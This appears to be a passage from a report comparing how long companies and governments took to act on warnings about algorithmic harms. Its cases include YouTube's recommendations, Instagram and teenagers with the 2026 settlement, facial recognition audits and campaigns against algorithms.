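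This is the best test of how recommendations affect someone with settled tastes, but earlier recommendations may have helped form those tastes. The test also compares against ordinary use of YouTube, in which people follow some suggestions, rather than against YouTube without a recommender system.

Newer studies have not ended the dispute. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues sent bots without viewing histories to YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times during the 2022 presidential campaign (*From institutional journalism to political extremes*, 2026). About 99% of the recommended videos by politicians with a party label came from the far left or far right. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of counts, but the share is about the same in both. The researchers did not compare this share with how many videos each party's politicians posted, so the result might reflect who was most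 active on YouTube. The imbalance was there from the start and mostly persisted in the bots' later recommendations.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in 2021 and again in 2022. They had enough viewing data for 52 people who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action for their views, and for 286 who had not changed. The 52 watched videos with 7% more angry language and 13% more grievance language. Yet their exposure to both fell during the year, and CNN and Fox were among the channels they watched unusually heavily. The study did not record what YouTube recommended to them, so it cannot show whether recommendations were responsible.

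Researchers may also have left out part of what shapes recommendations. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) point out that Google tracks visits to many news sites. They designed bots that read news articles before opening YouTube.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, a general law on recommender systems, in October 2022, and it has applied to YouTube since August 2023. Online platforms must explain in their terms of service the main factors that determine what they recommend. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year the serious risks that their systems pose, including to public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.

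The Act does not forbid companies to rank videos by watch time or to recommend extreme but legal ones. Each company makes the first judgment of its own risks, subject to review by outside auditors and regulators. Regulators have also used the law to challenge addictive design. Figeac and colleagues argue that a risk assessment limited to personalization would miss what the system shows everyone. Their bots started with no viewing history, yet most of the politicians YouTube showed them were from the political extremes. A feed without profiling may therefore do little to address this complaint. In the 2023 experiment, recommendations based on a far-right viewer's history were milder than the videos the viewer chose.

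The law also lets approved researchers request internal data on risks in the EU, but the detailed procedure took effect only in October 2025. The three 2026 studies all used bots or a survey company's panel instead of such data, and two of them used records from 2021 and 2022. Some research has become harder because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube has closed the data connections that many of the earlier bot studies depended on.

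### A quick response to a disputed warning

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Zunger's proposal to YouTube's change | 2016 – 2019 | 3 years |
| Tufekci's tweet to YouTube's change | October 2017 – January 2019 | 1 year, 3 months |
| Change in the United States to every market | January 2019 – March 2021 | 2 years, 2 months |
| Tufekci's tweet to Digital Services Act | October 2017 – October 2022 | 5 years |
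| Digital Services Act to effect on YouTube | October 2022 – August 2023 | 10 months |

In the Wall Street Journal's investigation of February 2018, YouTube executives had already acknowledged a problem with the recommendations. YouTube therefore took about four months after Tufekci's tweet to acknowledge the problem, and another 11 to decide on a change. That speed is poor evidence that the critics were right, because YouTube could end a run of bad publicity at little cost whether or not its recommendations had radicalized anyone. The change affected less than 1% of the videos on the site, and Goodrow wrote that many advertisers avoided such material anyway.

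The reassuring studies do not prove the critics wrong. If recommendations had drawn many people to extremist channels until the 2019 change stopped it, researchers in 2020 would have found few new viewers arriving that way. They would have found the same if there had never been much of a problem. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 support the second explanation, but they cannot rule out harm to a small group.

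YouTube's own figures support part of the warning. Watch time from these recommendations could not have fallen by 70% unless the system had been sending people to such videos. The figures don't show whether the videos made anyone more extreme. Answering that would require YouTube's records of what it recommended to individual viewers before 2019, along with evidence of how those viewers' opinions changed.

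## Instagram and teenagers

Some of Instagram's internal research became public, while the YouTube records that could settle the argument about its recommendations did not. Instagram's owner, Meta, studied in 2019 how the app affected teenagers, and a former employee gave the results to the press in 2021. American states sued in 2023. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 of them up to $17.1 billion over ten years and to change the app for users under 18. Researchers still disagree about how much Instagram harms teenagers' mental health.

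### What the company asked teenagers

In October 2019, Instagram's researchers presented a "teen mental health deep dive." They had interviewed 40 teenagers at length and surveyed about 2,500 more in Britain and the United States. They reported that teenagers, unprompted, blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram.

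A second study, a month later, asked users in several countries about 12 problems, such as loneliness and worries about their bodies. Users who had experienced one in the past 30 days then said whether Instagram made it better or worse, or made no difference. One slide summed up a result as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

That slide overstated the finding, because "one in three" referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If 400 girls in 1,000 had felt that way that month, a third of them would be about 133, or 13% of all the girls. The figures on suicidal thoughts are also smaller as a share of everyone surveyed. By Meta's count, about 1% of all the teenagers in that survey had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

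The answers also do not establish cause. A girl who feels worse after an hour on Instagram cannot know how she would have felt after an hour with a fashion magazine or with her classmates. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on the app because they are unhappy, and some may have blamed social media because of news coverage. The surveys had no comparison group of similar teenagers who did not use Instagram. Larger surveys in 2021 matched people's answers with the company's logs of what they had seen and for how long. This avoided relying on memory but did not solve the other problems.

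In a project called Daisy, the company tested one remedy by hiding like counts from some users and comparing them with users who could still see the counts. Overall well-being did not change. Instagram made hiding likes an option in May 2021 anyway, after an internal presentation predicted that the press and parents would see it as a sign that the company cared.

### The leak and Meta's reply

In March 2021, Zuckerberg told a congressional committee that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked Facebook for its own findings on young users, and the company replied with a letter that left out its studies.

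The Wall Street Journal published the findings on September 14, 2021. Its source was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company. Those documents also contained most of what is known about Facebook's ranking in Myanmar. Haugen revealed her identity in a television interview on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. She said that the company's leaders knew how to make Instagram safer but had put profit first, and she urged Congress to hold companies responsible for their ranking algorithms.

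Meta replied that the Journal had picked the worst numbers. On 11 of the 12 problems, all except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. This is a fair objection to the slide's wording. But the 11 favorable results come from the same kind of self-report as the unfavorable one, so they are no better as evidence of cause. Zuckerberg also asked why a company that did not care about harm would pay for research into it.

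On September 27, the company paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In December it introduced Take a Break, a reminder that users could switch on.

### Béjar's figures

Arturo Béjar ran engineering teams that built safety tools at Facebook until 2015. He returned as a consultant in 2019, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. On October 5, 2021, the day of Haugen's testimony, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives with figures from the company's surveys of users.

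About 51% of Instagram users surveyed said they had had a bad or harmful experience on the app in the previous week. Only 1% of those people reported it, and 2% of the reports got the material removed, which works out to about one removal for every 10,000 users. In answer to another question, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

Meta's public safety reports used a different measure, the share of all views that went to posts breaking its rules. That share can be tiny even when many teenagers have bad experiences. If one view in 2,000 shows bullying and a teenager looks at 1,400 posts a week, the teenager has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one such post that week. The public measure also misses private messages and anything hurtful that the rules permit. Béjar wanted the company to set goals based on what users experienced.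 Meta has answered that it uses both measures and that they do not conflict.

Béjar left in 2021 and took his account to the Journal and the Senate in November 2023. His email is the better of the two warnings to measure the delay from, because it went directly to the people who could change the product.

### Suing over design and deception

Section 230, which defeated the Rohingya plaintiffs, does not block every claim against an online service. Courts commonly ask what the company would have had to do to avoid liability. If the answer is to remove or rearrange users' posts, the claim usually fails.

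An important exception came from *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without altering users' messages. The table shows how this reasoning would apply to a hypothetical teenager with an eating disorder.

| Her complaint | What it concerns | Effect of Section 230 |
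|---|---|---|
| Instagram left up a video praising starvation | Another user's post | Usually blocks the claim |
| Instagram kept recommending such videos | The selection of posts | Courts disagree |
| Her parents had no good way to limit her time | The app's own tools | Usually allows the claim |
| The company called the app safe when its research showed risks | The company's own words | Usually allows the claim |

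The states built their case mostly on the last two rows of the table. More than 30 of them filed a joint federal suit in October 2023, and others sued in their own courts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found in an October 2024 order, reproduced by FindLaw, that an alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fitted readily within the states' consumer laws. But she held that Section 230 protected Meta on several design features, including its recommendations. In Los Angeles, the state judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed a jury to consider negligence claims about features such as endless scrolling. Design claims therefore got around Section 230 only in part, and the result depended on the court.

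Appeals courts have yet to resolve the disagreement. Meta tried to appeal on Section 230 before the states' trial, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had no jurisdiction at that stage, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organization that had supported the states in the appeal. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argues that lawyers have simply relabeled editorial decisions as product defects, and that the same tactic will work against any website. His objection is strongest for recommendations and endless feeds, which are hard to separate from the posts they deliver, and much weaker against a claim that a company lied about its own research.

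Internal documents mattered because a deception claim requires evidence that what a company said differed from what it knew. Outsiders had Zuckerberg's statement to Congress but not the internal slides. The Journal's reports gave the states a reason to open an investigation, which they announced in November 2021. Their lawsuit then gave them the power to demand more documents, and EPIC notes that their claims relied heavily on research and messages obtained this way.

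One of those documents described a 2020 experiment by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. Participants stopped using Facebook for a week and reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness afterward, according to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta ended the project and says it did so because the method was flawed. The objection is reasonable, since people who know they have quit may report feeling better because they expect to. But the company could have designed a better study, and the result was stronger evidence of causation than anything in the leaked surveys.

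### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico had sued separately in December 2023, accusing Meta of exposing children to sexual predators as well as misleading the public. On March 24, 2026, after one day of deliberation, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports a penalty of $375 million, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which works out to 75,000 violations. Meta said it works hard to keep people safe, is open about the difficulty of finding harmful content, and would appeal.

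The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported, and the damages came to $6 million. The plaintiff, 20-year-old Kaley G.M., said the companies had deliberately hooked her as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and YouTube blamed her difficult upbringing and denied that social media is clinically addictive. The sum was trivial for both companies, but TheWrap counted more than 1,600 similar suits, which would cost more than $9.6 billion at $6 million each.

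In a second phase of the New Mexico case, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large that a court can order someone to fix. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, add warnings, and restrict AI chatbots. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

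Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, the features at the center of the addiction argument. He reasoned that Meta's competitors use them too, so a ban on Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. By that reasoning, a court could restrict a feature used across an industry only if every company in the industry were a party to the case.

Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares the state's total of $942 million with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days.

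### The August settlement

The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, and Béjar testified in the first week. Zuckerberg was due to testify, but Meta settled on August 26 without admitting wrongdoing. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day after questioning the lawyers, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

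Part of the settlement with Meta depends on companies that did not sign it. The table combines terms from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the news service MLex (2026).

| Term for users under 18 | Guaranteed | If rivals accept similar terms |
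|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours for Instagram and Facebook together | 1 hour on each platform |
| How long the limit lasts | 5 years | 10 years |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payment to the states over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. The app must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. It must silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, which addresses the failure Béjar described in 2021. It has a year to build a system that distinguishes children, teenagers and adults, and most of the other protections will depend on how well that system works.

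Teenagers can choose a chronological feed that does not use their personal data, and parents can make it the default. Otherwise the personalized feed stays. EPIC calls the chronological feed the deal's most significant lever for reducing compulsive use, and regrets that it is optional. Infinite scroll also stays. The settlement therefore changes little in the ranking, where Section 230 gave Meta its best defense. The evidence for the settlement's other measures is uneven. Project Daisy found that hiding likes did not measurably improve well-being, though the rest of the app was unchanged in that test.

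An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, systems and raw data. The auditor can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. It also quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who expects the reports to be confidential. If he is right, parents and researchers will again have to rely on what Meta chooses to publish.

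About $5 billion of Meta's settlement with the states, or roughly 30%, is payable only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and pay a comparable sum themselves. Some summaries of the deal also list Snapchat. Neither Google nor TikTok immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. In November, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, still said Meta would only "potentially" pay the full amount. AEI puts the total at about $18 billion because it includes a separate agreement with Texas.

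Even if the settlement totals $17.1 billion, Meta would pay about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About $600 million of that total is for claims over Cambridge Analytica, the unrelated privacy scandal that brought Zuckerberg before Congress in 2018.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement falls short of what his state won in court, which included a ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. The settlement's time limits are stricter, however, since 90 hours a month is three hours a day. Other critics think the states got too much. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists the objection that some of the terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them, and *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports the same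 complaint from observers. A company can agree to more than a law could require, which made a settlement quicker than legislation, but the terms will expire.

### The European Commission's finding

The European Union addressed the same features through the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, and in July 2026 it preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Act (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said Meta had not adequately assessed their risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

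Under this law, the Commission does not have to show that Meta lied or that the app made a particular child ill. It can also act against the recommender system, which the American cases mostly did not address. The fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 figures, close to the guaranteed part of the American settlement. However, a preliminary finding is not binding, and Meta can contest it or offer changes, so it does not count as uptake.

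### How much harm does social media do?

Rates of depression among American teenagers, especially girls, rose sharply after about 2012, as smartphones and Instagram spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause. The timing fits, but many other things changed in the same years, so researchers have tried to measure the link in individuals instead.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. They ran the comparison in thousands of defensible ways so that the result would not depend on one choice of questions. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this figure combines television with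 social media and boys with girls, which dilutes the effect on the group most at risk.

Some evidence supports that objection. Yvonne Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, studied 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Girls who used social media for five or more hours a day scored 50% higher for depressive symptoms than girls who used it for one to three hours. For boys the difference was 35%. But this is also a correlation, and a depressed girl may be on her phone for five hours because she has stopped going out.

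Facebook's early rollout allowed a better test of cause. The site opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 47th. The students were older than the teenagers in the lawsuits, and Facebook had no ranked feed in those years.

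The largest experiment on Instagram took place before the 2020 US election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid adults to leave one of the apps, some for six weeks and a control group for one week. No one under 18 took part. Among 15,585 Instagram users, those who stayed away longer reported an improvement in emotional state of 0.041 standard deviations relative to the control group, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Nearly all of the effect seems to have come from women under 25, who improved by about 0.11 standard deviations. They are the participants most like the girls in Meta's surveys, but the researchers had not planned to analyze them separately, so this result needs to be replicated.

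Smaller experiments disagree with each other. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* and found an average effect of 0.088, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt's side replies that many of these studies lasted a week or less, and that people who have just quit may feel worse before they feel better. Every experiment of this kind also has a more basic limitation. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, which wouldn't happen if they all left together, so one person's break can understate what a limit on every teenager would do.

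In December 2023, a committee of the National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks the word "addiction" may fit a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority of young users.

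A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a small share of teenagers. If 5% of teenagers got worse by one standard deviation and the other 95% did not change, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is in the range these studies report. Among 20 million teenage users, 5% would be a million people. Most of the studies report only averages, so they cannot show whether the harm is distributed this way. On present evidence, a modest average effect that is larger for young women seems more likely than no effect or one large enough to be the main explanation for the rise in depression.

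Much of the legal case did not depend on whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. A company can mislead parents about a risk that later turns out to be small, and a 14-year-old who receives sexual messages from strangers is harmed even if she does not become more depressed.

### Two clocks

The delay runs from October 2019 if counted from the first of the two internal studies, and from September 2021 if counted from the Journal's public report.

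| Response | Date | From the internal study | From publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional reminders to take a break | December 2021 | 2 years, 2 months | 3 months |
| States' federal suit | October 2023 | 4 years | 2 years, 1 month |
| Teen Accounts | September 2024 | 4 years, 11 months | 3 years |
| New Mexico verdict | March 2026 | 6 years, 5 months | 4 years, 6 months |
| Settlement with the states | August 2026 | 6 years, 10 months | 4 years, 11 months |

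The launch of Teen Accounts is a better date for Meta's own response than the reminders of 2021, because users had to turn the reminders on, whereas Teen Accounts applied by default. Teen Accounts made teenagers' accounts private and restricted who could message them, but they were still a weak protection. In September 2025, Béjar and several academic and campaign groups published an audit of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available and found only eight that worked without limitations. Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content.

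The government response came with the settlement. Meta has never accepted that its design harmed teenagers in the way the states allege, so this report dates acknowledgement from the states' suit in October 2023. By that measure, recognition took four years. For the first 23 months, the findings were known only inside the company, and the states investigated for most of the remaining 25. The decision took another two years and ten months, during much of which the parties argued over which claims Section 230 allowed.

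## How the delays compare and which features of a warning went with action

The table compares the eight cases. The lists of people and the housing ads take two rows each, because Chicago and London ended their lists separately and Facebook restricted its ad-targeting menu years before it changed the software that delivers ads. The total is the time from the first warning to the date a change took effect. A plus sign marks a delay that was still running in December 2026.

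| Case | First warning | Acknowledged | Decided | In effect | Reversed | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal credit scores | 1982 | 2007, in part | No | No | Older rule withdrawn, 2026 | 44 years + |
| Access to credit scores (US) | Nov. 1997 | Sept. 2000 | Sept. 2000 | July 2001 | None known | 3 years, 8 months |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | Oct. 2016 | No | Apr. 2020 | Apr. 2020 | Disputed | 3 years, 6 months |
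| Chicago's list | Aug. 2016 | No | Aug. 2019 | Nov. 2019 | None known | 3 years, 2 months |
| London's Gangs Matrix | Oct. 2017 | Nov. 2018 | Nov. 2022 | Feb. 2024 | In part | 6 years, 4 months |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Nov. 2013 | Apr. 2018 | Apr. 2018 | June 2018 | None known | 4 years, 7 months |
| Housing ads: targeting | Oct. 2016 | Nov. 2016 | Mar. 2019 | Dec. 2019 | None known | 3 years, 2 months |
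| Housing ads: delivery | Aug. 2018 | Mar. 2019 | June 2022 | Jan. 2023 | Unclear since June 2026 | 4 years, 5 months |
| YouTube | Oct. 2017 | Feb. 2018 | Jan. 2019 | Jan. 2019 | None known | 1 year, 3 months |
| Instagram | Oct. 2019 | Oct. 2023 | Aug. 2026 | Not fully | None known | 6 years, 10 months + |

The effects test in credit law, which was withdrawn in 2026, was older than the first warning, so its withdrawal does not strictly count as undoing action taken on a warning. But it left borrowers with less federal protection than they had in 1982.

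The median of the ten totals is about four years. Both unfinished delays are already longer than that, so the median will stay the same however long they last. It also stays the same if Facebook's delay is counted as the 13 months it took to disable ethnic exclusions, or YouTube's as the 3 years and 5 months it took to extend its change to every market. The median describes ten well-known disputes, not warnings in general.

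### Where the time went

The next table gives the longest stage in each case and separates the system owner's response from the government's. The last two columns give the time from the first warning to the date a change took effect, except that the government figure for London ends at the regulator's order and the one for Instagram ends at the settlement.

| Case | Longest stage | Owner's first substantial change | Law, official order or legal settlement |
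|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal credit scores | Recognition, 25 years | None dated | None, 44 years + |
| Access to credit scores (US) | Recognition, 2 years, 10 months | 3 years, 4 months | 3 years, 8 months |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | Cannot be split | 3 years, 6 months | None |
| Chicago's list | Cannot be split | 3 years, 2 months | None |
| London's Gangs Matrix | Decision, 4 years | 6 years, 4 months | 1 year, 1 month |
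| Facebook in Myanmar | Recognition, 4 years, 5 months | 4 years, 7 months | None, 13 years + |
| Housing ads: targeting | Decision, 2 years, 4 months | 1 year, 1 month | 3 years, 2 months |
| Housing ads: delivery | Decision, 3 years, 3 months | 4 years, 5 months | 4 years, 5 months |
| YouTube | Decision, 11 months | 1 year, 3 months | 5 years, 10 months |
| Instagram | Recognition, 4 years | 4 years, 11 months | 6 years, 10 months |

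In four of the eight cases, most of the delay came before acknowledgement. Missing facts explain much of the wait in only one of them, unequal credit scores, although a delay at that stage would normally suggest ignorance. In the other three (access to scores, Myanmar and Instagram), the owner knew from the start or soon after.

Effect delay was never the longest stage, although it would be for YouTube if it included the time until the change reached every market. Changes usually arrived within about a year of a binding decision, so an organization that wants to shorten these delays has little to gain from faster implementation.

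In the cases of access to scores, ad targeting, YouTube and Instagram, companies changed their products before any law or settlement took effect, but some of them were already under legal pressure. Fair Isaac began selling scores to the public after California had passed its disclosure law, and Meta launched Teen Accounts 11 months after the states sued. By contrast, London's police kept the list for more than five years after the regulator's order.

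### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Eight cases are too few to support much of a pattern, but Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied a larger set in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. They examined 40 systems that critics had wanted to shut down, from chatbots to software that grades exams. They looked for cases in three databases of AI incidents and in research articles, and asked experts for others. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of events. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study, some voluntarily and some because a court or a new law forced them to.

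The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped phases or went through them in a different order. Critics find out that a system exists or does harm (discovery), gather evidence (diagnosis) and spread it (dissemination). They then argue with the owner (dialogue) until someone decides whether to repair or abandon the system (decision). The last phase, death, covers what happens afterward, including whether the owner compensates anyone and whether the software reappears elsewhere.

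These phases can take days or years. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave advice, such as counting calories, that might trigger an eating disorder. An association vice president accused her of lying. Two days later the association announced that it would shut the chatbot down. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut many disabled people's hours of home care, and the state stopped using it only three years later, after losing in court.

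Johnson and colleagues compared the quick cases with the slow ones and identified seven factors.

| Factor | Owners tended to give up sooner when |
|---|---|
| People affected | They used the product themselves and knew it was there |
| Stated purpose | The owner had said what the system was for, so critics could dispute it |
| Dependence | No other process relied on the system |
| Public notice | The owner announced the system before using it |
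| Access | Outsiders could test it |
| Visibility | The press or social media spread the criticism |
| Regulation | Lawmakers were willing to ban the system outright |

The third factor fits the eight cases well, since lenders depended on credit scores far more than the police depended on their software. Telling the public before a system is used also seems to matter. Missouri published a new home care algorithm before using it, which gave outside researchers time to find that it would severely cut care for many people. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard of it.

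The first factor fits less well. If consumer products are dropped faster than systems used on unaware people, Instagram and Facebook should have changed faster than the police did. But after being warned, Chicago and Los Angeles took less time to drop their software than Facebook took to hire enough reviewers for Myanmar. One reason may be that the 40 cases include chatbots and small features that their owners could switch off, while Facebook's owner was not going to shut down the whole platform.

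Every case that ended through a court or a regulator took much longer than the others, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's disability benefits, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement. But courts may not cause all of the delay. An owner who gives up easily never gets sued, so the cases that reach a judge are mostly those in which the owner resisted from the start, and they might have lasted even longer without a judge.

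The European cases do not support another conclusion Johnson and colleagues draw, that passing a new ban takes far less time than getting a court to apply an old law. It may be true of cities, and Somerville, Massachusetts, is one of their examples. Britain's data protection regulator used existing law against the Gangs Matrix in 13 months, while the EU ban on some crime predictions took nearly three and a half years from the first call for it. The Digital Services Act began to apply to YouTube almost six years after the first public warning.

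The researchers picked the 40 cases for variety and good documentation, so the 24 abandoned systems can't be read as a success rate. They also count a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it, so PredPol counts even though many police agencies kept using it. They write that visible criticism was "significantly more likely" to get a response, but give no counts or statistical test.

### Facial recognition companies, named and unnamed

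The clearest comparison of this kind concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In their 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They used portraits of members of parliament, chosen so that darker-skinned people and women were well represented. All three products made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

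*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
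| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and the other two companies released theirs within seven months. The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in 2018, though neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Their results were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

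The comparison shows that the three named companies could fix most of the problem within months, and that two competitors, Amazon and Kairos, had not done so, although they could have read the same study. Naming may not explain the whole difference, because nobody tested either competitor in 2017, and one or both may have improved by just as much from a worse start. The researchers also had reasons for choosing these two, since Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon was selling facial recognition to the police. Two of the three named companies referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of cause than the timing alone.

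The repairs also focused on problems that auditors had tested or that legal targets covered. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing sex, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. Meta corrected its ad delivery system much more for housing ads, where legal targets applied, than for job ads.

Making facial recognition more accurate did not satisfy critics who opposed any police use of it. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused sales to police in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder and more than two years after the audit. According to Johnson and colleagues, many organizations cited Gender Shades when they restricted the technology. When the protests began, people who wanted such restrictions could already cite the audit.

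### What happens to most audits

Gender Shades is unusual among audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022 with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. Only some of the audits led to a change in a product or a policy. Most of the academic audits of particular products, models or algorithms only measured a problem. About a third of their abstracts mentioned bias, and 14% used the word "accountability".

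The audits that had more effect named a particular system and specified what its owner should do. Who carried out the audit, and whether it came before or after the product's release, seemed to matter less. Vagueness can weaken a warning, as it did in an audit of the hiring company HireVue. HireVue hired a consultancy and set the limits of its review, which critics found too general to support any specific demand. The company later said it would stop analyzing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy organization filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

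Birhane and colleagues found the largest effects in journalism, but the comparison isn't quite fair to academics. They compared ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent investigative outlets, with every audit paper they could find at a range of conferences. A collection of every local newspaper story about an algorithm would probably show smaller effects. Journalists also choose stories partly because they expect somebody to respond.

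Even a successful test can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations and found that many results were hard to reproduce and did not stay valid for long. The paper points out that a regulator cannot demand a change, or check that a company has made it, based on a finding that nobody can reproduce. A system's owner can use an outdated finding to its advantage without lying, as Chicago's police did after RAND's evaluation.

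### What insiders add

An outside audit can show what a system does, but rarely what its owner knew. The best statistics on insiders come from financial fraud. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,133 US enforcement actions between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. Those cases had higher penalties and longer prison sentences, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the fraud. They also lasted about ten months longer.

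The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, adds that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. The two findings are compatible because a regulator that already has documents can open a case earlier and then has more to investigate.

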